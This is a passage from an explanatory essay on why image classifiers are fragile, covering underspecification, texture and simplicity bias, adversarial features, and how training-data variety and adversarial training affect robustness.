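where x is the input, W is a matrix of random weights that never change, σ is a simple nonlinear function and θ is a list of weights that the network learns. The product Wx gives the network a set of random features, and training only decides how to combine them. If there are more features than training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. The analysis uses the smallest such θ, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

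Two of these networks with independently drawn W have the same held-out error when the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions are all very large, but they compute very different functions. Each network has a small fixed shift that can triple its error when added to every test input, while hardly affecting the other network.

The random draw of W determines where the network is weak. Every network of this kind has a weak spot, so drawing W again only moves it. Two equally accurate networks respond differently to a particular shift, but neither is more robust against an attacker who can choose the shift. If adversarial weakness in image classifiers worked this way, training more copies and keeping the best would not protect against such an attacker.

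The inputs in this model are random numbers and the correct answer is a linear function of them, so the model can't show how large such effects are for photographs.

### Networks of different designs

A new random seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to training, so networks with different architectures or training methods might differ more in robustness at the same held-out accuracy.

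The cleanest comparison would be between networks with closely matched accuracy. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) includes some near matches. Two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt101, scored 99.6% and 99.5% on undistorted images, but their relative robustness averaged 0.784 and 0.680 over five kinds of distortion. They differed most on images that kept only fine detail, where they scored 0.800 and 0.515. ConvNeXt was more robust despite its lower shape bias.

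That is a much larger difference than most of those between seeds, but the networks' similar accuracies are weak evidence that they fit the data equally well. The test was so easy that even VGG11, a much older and simpler network, scored 97.8%. Two networks can both score over 99% on such a test and still differ on a harder one. Differences in training may also account for part of the gap.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured the robustness of 326 publicly available networks by dividing each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. A network that drops from 80% to 40% and one that drops from 60% to 30% both get 0.5, so a network doesn't count as robust just because it is accurate on ordinary images.

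By this measure, robustness sometimes fell as accuracy rose, or the reverse. Vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more accurate than those trained on the standard version, but less robust to adversarial attacks. Networks that learned their features without labels, and used labels only to train a final layer, did worse than ordinary networks on most measures, but not on sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar kinds of image. But dividing by accuracy is only a rough substitute for comparing equally accurate networks, because a training method that changes both accuracy and robustness may change them for different reasons.

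### Images that only one network recognises

Robustness tests change a recognisable picture and check whether the network still recognises it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead looked for images that a network treats the same as, say, a photograph of a dog, and checked whether people would recognise a dog in them.

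Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given system processes as the same. To make one for a network, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at a chosen layer. They then took random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. All later layers receive their input from that one, so they also respond in nearly the same way and the network gives the same answer. The researchers kept an image only if the network put it in the same class as the photograph and the activity from the two matched much more closely than the activity from random pairs of images.

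If a network were insensitive to the same image differences as people, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Participants sorted the metamers into sixteen categories, as in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. They could recognise metamers from early layers, which mostly looked like the original photographs. Metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and participants did little better than guessing. This was true of all ten standard networks in the first experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Neither learning without labels nor training on images with altered textures, which was meant to reduce reliance on texture, solved the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

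Other networks also usually failed to recognise these metamers. When Feather and colleagues showed the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, most of the answers were wrong. Across the whole set of networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks could. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network rather than required by the task.

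People might have such peculiarities too. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody can measure a person's brain activity in enough detail to make metamers for that person. Feather and colleagues replied that some changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so the peculiarities can't be an unavoidable part of recognising objects.

The finding is compatible with the 2021 comparison, in which most networks made much the same mistakes. That comparison used photographs, drawings and distorted images that people could often recognise. Two networks can agree on nearly all of those and still disagree on images that look like static, which no training set or ordinary test contains. Metamers are good evidence that different networks compute different functions, which the first step of the argument for underspecification requires.

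The metamer results are weaker evidence that those functions differ in robustness. The networks ranged from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which differ widely in accuracy. More importantly, networks with more recognisable metamers were no more robust on ImageNet-C or on the 2021 test sets, with correlations of about −0.16 and −0.17, neither statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust to adversarial attacks, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

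### Scattered failures and shared failures

The ImageNet experiments with retrained copies included no human participants, so they don't directly measure how much of the gap between people and networks comes from the random seed, but we can estimate it roughly. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of fifty copies should be about 2.25 standard deviations better than the average one. For ResNet-50, that is about 1.6 percentage points on motion blur, 1.8 on contrast and 5.4 on pixelation. In the 2018 experiments, a network trained on clean images was 29 points behind people on blur and 35 points behind on low contrast. The tests used different categories and distortion strengths, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but picking the best seed would close roughly a twentieth of those gaps.

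Changes other than the seed matter far more. BiT was 37 points more accurate than ResNet-50 when the contrast changed and 42 points more accurate under motion blur, but only 10 points more accurate on ordinary images. None of these experiments measured how much seeds affect an image classifier's resistance to adversarial attacks, so the estimate of the seed's effect applies only to distortions.

The objection that seeds affect robustness only modestly is therefore correct. Most of the gap in 2018 was a failure that copies trained from different seeds would all have shared. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a network can fail outside its training distribution, and only one of them would make the copies differ.

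In a structural conflict, the training data reward the wrong cue. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgment, which may use information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate network on held-out images has to use the ink. Every well-trained copy of the network will therefore use it and fail on patients whose skin nobody has marked. Fixing this requires changing the data or accepting lower held-out accuracy.

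With underspecification, a network that uses the right cue would do as well on held-out images as one that doesn't, and the data don't determine which one training produces. Networks that differ only in their random seed may then differ in robustness. This is the more hopeful case, because an added constraint could make the network more robust without making it less accurate on ordinary images.

A small spread, though, doesn't show that the data are in structural conflict with robust vision. The data may leave the choice of cue open, while the architecture and the optimiser lead every copy to use the same cue. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour and shape predicted the label equally well, but the networks favoured colour. Fifty copies of such a network could all depend on colour, and the seed test would find little spread even though shape fits the labels equally well. D'Amour and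 colleagues accordingly describe their test as conservative, since a large spread shows that training is underspecified but a small one doesn't rule that out.

The 2018 experiments give some reason to think this happens with distorted photographs. Training on distorted images made the same architecture much more robust, so more robust functions were available to it. Results varied little between seeds, which suggests that training on clean photographs would rarely, if ever, produce such a function by chance.

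## Why does training settle on fragile solutions?

Training repeatedly settles on fragile solutions. If the dataset left the choice between a robust rule and a fragile one entirely open, we would expect training to produce a mix of both. But copies of a network trained with different random seeds are about equally robust, and in the 2021 comparison even networks of different designs made much the same mistakes. The evidence suggests that both the photographs and the way networks learn from them push training toward fragile solutions.

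### Networks that fail on the same images

*Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared sixteen standard convolutional networks with ten people. Some test images were cue conflicts, such as a cat with elephant skin, where the shape counted as the correct answer. Error consistency is 0 when two sets of mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. On the cue conflicts, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers modelled on the primate brain. Pairs of people averaged 0.33, while ResNet-50 and people averaged 0.07.

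The low error consistency with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because people named the shape in about 78% of these images and ResNet-50 in 18%. With accuracies that far apart, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, even if people recognise every shape that the network does. The agreement between the two networks is more informative. They failed on nearly the same images, and these weren't too hard in themselves, since people could name most of the shapes.

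On ordinary photographs, the networks agree largely because many images are either easy for all of them or too hard for all of them. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained thirteen networks on ImageNet, varying settings such as the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the images, usually one at a time. The networks were right on about 69% of held-out images. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the images, and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%. If all images were equally hard and the networks' mistakes were unrelated, all thirteen would be right on only 0.69¹³, or about 0.8%, of the images.

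The pattern held for eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a BagNet and an adversarially trained network. At least ten of the eleven classified 46.0% of the images correctly ("trivial") and another 11.5% incorrectly ("impossible"). When Meding and colleagues removed both groups, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They concluded that the networks had learned different rules, and that the very easy and very hard images had hidden the differences.

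The method itself causes part of this drop. At least two of the eleven networks disagreed with the rest on every remaining image, so at most 37 of the 55 pairs could agree on any one of them. Still, networks can agree on most photographs just because most are easy or hard for all of them. Even people with no experience of machine learning could identify, 81% of the time, which of two images was easy for networks. The impossible images more often showed several kinds of object, or an object presented in an odd way.

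That can't explain why the networks shared a weakness on the cue-conflict images, which were mostly easy for people.

### Small patches are enough

Networks can neglect overall shape partly because ImageNet hardly requires them to use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019) demonstrated this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with BagNet, a modified ResNet-50. BagNet computes a score for every class from each small square patch of the photograph, without any information about the rest. It then averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so a photograph of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

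With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class for 87.6% of images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Some of the patches it relied on had little to do with the object. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera.

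A rule that ignores how the parts of an object fit together can classify most ImageNet test images correctly. Ordinary networks may not use such a rule, since they can also combine information from distant parts of the image. To find out, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs so that the local patterns survived but the overall arrangement didn't. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise.

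They also masked several patches of a photograph, first separately and then together. In BagNet, the effect of masking distant patches together is exactly the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks. Later networks therefore rely less exclusively on local patterns, though the 2026 failures on outlines filled with small crosses suggest that many still rely on them heavily.

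### Easy cues win

When a local rule and a shape rule predict the labels equally well, training can favor the local one because its cue is stronger in the input. In the two-cue classifier, suppose texture is three times as strong as shape, so the score is a·s + 3b·t. When the cues agree, increasing b raises the score three times as fast as increasing a, so gradient descent changes b three times as much. If both weights start at zero, b ends up at 3a, and texture contributes 3b = 9a to the score, nine times as much as shape. Slightly different starting weights would hardly matter, so every copy would follow texture.

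Networks can rely on an easy cue even when it predicts the label less well than a harder one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string contained a cue that a single layer could extract, and the second half contained one that took several layers. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time.

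Hermann and Lampinen found that training on an easy cue also makes networks' representations more similar from one run to the next than training on a hard cue does. In their generated images, where shape was easier to extract than texture, the similarity was 0.62 between networks trained to name shapes and 0.41 between networks trained to name textures. A preference for easy cues could therefore explain some of the agreement between networks as well as their fragility.

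*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. If all the cats lie to the right of zero on some scale and all the elephants to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If cats and elephants alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find solutions that use the simplest cues.

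In one of their experiments, each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four well-known architectures, including ResNet-50, learned to classify the images perfectly. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, but fell to chance when they shuffled the digits instead. The photographs weren't too difficult to learn, since one of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digits.

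Like Hermann and Lampinen, Shah and colleagues found that networks could favor a simple cue over a more predictive one. When a simple cue allowed 95% accuracy and several complex cues allowed 100%, their networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on held-out data. The same networks reached 100% once the simple cue was removed. The bias toward simple cues therefore hurt ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

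Relying on a single cue also makes a network easy to attack. If a classifier averages fifty equally good cues, an attacker has to alter many of them, and the total change must be about seven (√50) times as large as for a classifier that uses only one. Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that fooled a network on many of the digit-and-photograph images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digits. On simpler data, three different kinds of network had almost exactly the same weak spot. Neither averaging the answers of several networks nor adversarial training got the networks to use the complex cues.

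All of this evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers can control how simple each cue is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined features rigorously for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

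Simplicity doesn't obviously explain why networks trained on photographs rely more on texture than shape. Shape was the easier feature in Hermann and Lampinen's generated images. They also cite a finding from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) that shape was easier to recover than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Such a network evidently extracts a good deal of information about shape but makes limited use of it in its answers. Something about the photographs must make texture more useful for predicting the label, or easier for the last layers to use.

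### Fragile cues that predict the right answer

A cue can also be fragile and still be a very good guide to the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are open to adversarial attack largely because photographs contain many such cues. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

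E[y·f(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful when this remains true after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a faint pattern of pixels has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of images. Its usefulness, the share of images where it matches minus the share where it doesn't, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If a tiny change can reverse the pattern in any image, an attacker can make it mismatch the label every time, so its usefulness under attack is −1. Suppose also that an animal's outline matches the label in 90% of images and that no small change affects it. Its usefulness is 0.8 with or without an attack. Ordinary training doesn't account for attacks, so it favors giving the faint pattern more weight.

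To test whether real photographs contain cues like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels mostly look wrong to people:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, where it reached 95.3% on held-out images.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they always took the next class in the list, so every dog got the target "frog".
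3. They altered each photograph slightly until the network classified it as the target. If spread evenly, the largest change they allowed would shift each colour value by about 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
4. They replaced the true label with the target. The dog still looked like a dog, but its label was now "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

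With random targets, the new network was right on 63.3% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. About a tenth of the images in every class of its training set, including dogs, had the label "dog" by chance. Only the small alterations linked the training images to their labels, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. The network scored 87.9% on a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups.

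In this version, altering a picture toward "frog" may make it slightly more frog-like in ways that people could in principle notice, which could have helped accuracy a little. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh which found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

The version with the next class in the list avoids this problem. There the visible object predicts the label perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would call every dog in normal photographs a frog and score 0%. The actual network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet animals. On CIFAR-10, it chose the next class in the list only 16.2% of the time. So the network relied more on changes that people can barely detect than on the visible object.

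A control experiment used an adversarially trained network to compute the alterations. Such a network responds much less to faint patterns, so the alterations contained few of them. This time the new network learned from the visible objects. It classified only 5.8% of normal photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class.

They also tried removing the fragile cues. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activity in its second-to-last layer for both. They gave the result the first photograph's label. They then trained a network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an attack.

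| Training | No attack | Small attack | Attack twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a far more robust network, which is good evidence that the original images contributed to the fragility. But the rebuilt images don't remove the need for adversarial training, because making them required an adversarially trained network.

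The theory also explains why an attack computed for one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images.

But fragile cues don't account for every successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that don't transfer between networks, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Similarly, the weak spots in D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature networks moved whenever the random weights changed.

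*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also objects that high accuracy on one classification task doesn't show that fragile cues are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. But even under this narrower definition of "useful", a network trained only to classify will still tend to learn fragile cues, because using anything that predicts the label lowers its loss.

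### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

ResNet-50 learns to classify mainly by texture when it trains on ImageNet's photographs, but nothing in its design prevents it from learning to classify by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported that this network gave a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. They also trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which they had restyled every picture so that its texture no longer indicated its class, and it learned to classify by shape.

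Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann later reported that this raised the network's shape bias on cue-conflict images from 21% to 81%, and its error consistency with people from 0.07 to 0.20. Some of the increase in error consistency was automatic, because a network that names the shape more often has an accuracy closer to that of people, which raises the highest error consistency it can reach.

The full title of the 2018 paper adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Restyling seems to have helped with some distortions, but besides making the network rely more on shape, it also exposes the network to a much wider variety of colours and surface patterns. That variety might improve robustness by itself, as SimCLR's image alterations and carefully tuned noise did in other experiments.

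To separate the two explanations, researchers can look at networks that acquired a shape bias another way. In the 2021 comparison, adversarial training raised shape bias but lowered distortion robustness. ConvNeXt was more robust than ResNeXt101 despite its lower shape bias. A strong shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to distortions, and a network doesn't need one to be more robust than another.

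A network might recognize the cat in a cue-conflict image from sharp edges that a little blur or noise would erase. It would then have a high shape bias but still fail in fog. The restyled images remain important because they show that changing the training images can reverse a network's preference, but the original explanation for the gain in robustness has not held up well.

### What a useful constraint has to oppose

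These experiments suggest that the data and the usual training often favour solutions that are not human-like. The third claim in the argument for added constraints was only that neither favours human-like solutions, so the problem may be worse than that claim implied. Any cue that predicts the labels helps reduce the training loss, and training tends to pick up the easiest cues. A constraint that only reduces the network's freedom may therefore not improve robustness.

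For example, suppose weight decay gives the two-cue classifier with strong texture the smallest weights that give a score of 1 on ordinary images of cats. The only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which minimises a² + b² while keeping a + 3b = 1, so any two copies would agree on every image. But a cat with elephant skin gets a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so every copy classifies it as an elephant. A heavy penalty on b alone would correct this, as would training on enough conflicting images labelled "cat", because both specifically reduce the weight on texture.

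How much accuracy a network loses from such a correction depends on why it used the fragile cue. If the cue was merely easier, as with the digits, giving it up need not lower accuracy, and could even improve it where the easy cue was right only 95% of the time. If the cue contains information that the robust cues lack, giving it up will lower held-out accuracy, as in a structural conflict. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered held-out accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, though this doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task that a classifier could solve with perfect accuracy and robustness, but on which ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile classifier.

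More photographs would counteract training's preference for fragile cues only to the extent that they included images in which those cues are missing or point to the wrong class.

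## Would more images be enough?

If Hasson and colleagues are right, training on a large and varied enough collection of photographs should make networks robust without any constraint added by hand. Networks trained on far more images have become much more robust to distortions and changes of style. But most of this improvement seems to come from the variety of the images rather than their number, and almost none of it carries over to adversarial attacks.

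### A billion pictures from Instagram

In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested networks that Facebook had trained first on about a billion Instagram pictures with noisy labels and then on ImageNet. One of these networks had the same architecture as a network trained only on ImageNet, so the difference between the two came from the training data.

Orhan measured each network's errors on the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C as a percentage of AlexNet's. The ImageNet network scored 66.6%, its Instagram counterpart 51.7%, and the largest Instagram network 45.7%. Part of this improvement could come from better object recognition in general, since accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 79.3% to 82.2% for the matched pair. So Orhan also counted only the extra errors that the corruptions caused. These fell from 91.1% of AlexNet's to 65.6%, so robustness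 itself improved.

Shape bias improved less, rising from 25.9% to 39.1% for the matched pair and reaching 42.8% in the largest network, compared with 95.9% for people. Orhan thought this was to be expected if texture predicts the labels about as well on Instagram as on ImageNet, because training on more images of that kind would not make a network rely less on texture.

The comparison can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more varied ones. Facebook used several hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains, but Instagram probably also supplied more kinds of image, including blurred, filtered and badly lit ones.

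### Separating number from variety

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, made the question more pressing. One network processes the image and another the text, and training makes their outputs similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It was much more robust than earlier networks to photographs from new sources, but it differed from them in several ways at once.

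Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective. They measured effective robustness, which is

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

Here acc_new is a network's accuracy on images from a new source, and β is a curve, fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, that predicts acc_new from a network's ImageNet accuracy. For instance, networks trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses about 6. If both score 75% on ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained network scores 63% on ImageNetV2 and CLIP scores 69%, so CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

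Earlier experiments had already shown that the number of images alone doesn't change effective robustness. When researchers trained networks on random subsets of a collection, accuracy fell on both old and new images, but the relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same. A network trained on more images of the same kind will usually recognise more sketches, but only as many more as its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict.

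To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. Both followed about the same curve, and neither came close to CLIP. They also trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new sources. A CLIP model trained on all the captions did only slightly better, scoring 37.9% and 19.9%.

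They concluded that almost all of CLIP's robustness comes from its training distribution. Captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without paying people to label them. If so, the relatively human-like mistakes that Xu and colleagues found in vision-language models may also come more from the images than from the text.

### Taking the sketches out

More varied training images could rule out fragile solutions in general, or they could help only because some of them resemble the test images, as may have happened in the 2021 distortion tests. Sketches and paintings are common on the web, so sketches may not be out-of-distribution for CLIP.

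In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed images that closely resembled test sketches from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. For each sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

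CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on sketches. CLIP's lead therefore shrank from about 36 points to 31, which means it kept roughly 85% of its lead.

Deleting the close matches to a test sketch of a dog leaves plenty of other sketches, which can still teach a network to recognise things without colour or texture. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that variety had given CLIP more general features. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after a similar pruning in 2023 were renditions.

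They then trained CLIP on different mixtures of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing misfiled images from the tests.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

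Replacing under a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The total number of images stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference. Adding more photographs didn't help much. Networks trained only on photographs, from 4 to 57 million of them, were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as networks trained on random samples of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

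"Illusion" is a fair criticism of the benchmark but a less fair objection to variety as a constraint, since people have also seen many drawings. A sketch of a cat has no fur texture, so it works like the conflicting image in the two-cue example. The value of variety depends on whether training on one unusual style helps with styles still missing from the training set.

Training on more varied images helps, up to a point. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on image sets of comparable size with different mixtures of styles. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model whose training also included sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so the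 other styles alone closed a little over two-fifths of the gap. This approach failed when doodles were the style left out of training, apparently because they have too little in common with the other styles.

Extra images can also create a new shortcut. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the varied mixture and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to classify every sketch as one of the classes sketched in its training data. To check, they instead added sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Variety helps most when style and class vary independently.

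Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also became more robust with more variety, but CLIP remained more robust than they were. Captions or CLIP's objective may therefore contribute more than Fang and colleagues found. The LAION-C results suggest that some robustness at the largest scale extends beyond what the training images contained.

### Too few hard photographs

A large dataset can still contain few images that are hard to recognise. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty by how long people need to look at an image. They showed 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and asked participants which of 50 household objects each image contained. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which most participants recognised the object.

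Nearly 90% of performance on these benchmarks came from images that were easy for people. The two collections had very similar distributions of difficulty, even though ObjectNet's contributors were asked to photograph objects at home from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. This added variety in viewpoint and setting but few hard images. One likely reason is that dataset builders usually keep only images on which several annotators quickly agree.

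Mayo and colleagues calculated the gap between each network's accuracy on ImageNet and its lower accuracy on ObjectNet, separately for easy and hard images. For people, the gap was close to zero. In most families of networks, larger versions had a smaller gap on easy images but hardly any improvement on hard ones, and in some families the gap on hard images widened. CLIP was the exception, with the gap narrowing on both, though the improvement seemed to slow in the largest versions. Laboratory participants given ten seconds per image were almost always right, even on the hardest images.

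The versions within a family differ mainly in the size of the network, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding images. CLIP's varied training set could explain why it was the exception, but Mayo and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Their result does show how an average score can overstate progress. When almost all the test images are easy, a network can raise its average a great deal without getting better at the hard ones.

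Images that took people longer to recognise also needed much smaller adversarial changes to fool a ResNet-50.

### Training against an attacker

Training on more ordinary images has improved adversarial robustness very little. To attack a network, researchers usually change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bring the total change back within the permitted size, and repeat. Taking more steps makes the search more thorough. Orhan tried attacks of 10 and 50 steps on the Instagram networks and compared them with a network that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet.

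| Network | No attack | 10-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on ImageNet | 79.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same architecture, Instagram and ImageNet | 82.2% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 65.3% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

After ten steps, the Instagram network looked fairly robust. With fifty, the attack succeeded on practically every image, so the extra training data had only made the harmful changes harder to find. Adversarial training was far more effective, with a tiny fraction of the images. (That network also had a somewhat different architecture, but this can hardly account for a difference of nearly 48 points.)

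Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where x is an image, y its label, L the loss and δ any permitted change, such as up to 8 steps in each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the attacker's best change, and the outer minimum makes the network as accurate as possible despite it. In practice, each round of training runs a short attack on the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the altered images get their original labels. An attack of ten steps makes each round about nine times as expensive.

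The attack reverses faint patterns in an image until they indicate the wrong class, while the image's label stays correct. Such images would rule out fragile solutions, but a collection of ordinary photographs, however large, will rarely contain one.

Adversarial training needs many examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses an artificial task in which each image is a list of random numbers, and the averages for one class are the negatives of those for the other. With a suitable amount of noise, one labelled example is enough for high ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires significantly more examples.

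Suppose each image consists of 10,000 numbers, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier can use one training example from the first class as its weights, multiply each number in a new image by its weight and add up the results. The weights are mostly noise, but over 10,000 numbers the noise largely cancels out. New images of the first class score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so their scores almost never fall below zero.

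If an attacker shifts each number by only 0.25 against the sign of its weight, the noise no longer cancels, and the score falls by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, so the score drops by about 10,200 and the classifier does no better than chance. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, much of their noise disappears and the sum falls to about 15,000. The attack then lowers the score by only about 3,800, which is almost never enough to change the answer.

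*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a lower bound of order √d on the number of examples such a classifier needs to be robust, where d is the number of values in each image. With a hundred times as many values per image, it would need about ten times as many examples. This rate may not apply to photographs, which are not lists of independent noisy numbers, but the mechanism helps explain why the number of examples matters more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. An attacker can exploit small errors in the weights that would cancel out on ordinary images.

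### A ceiling near 90%

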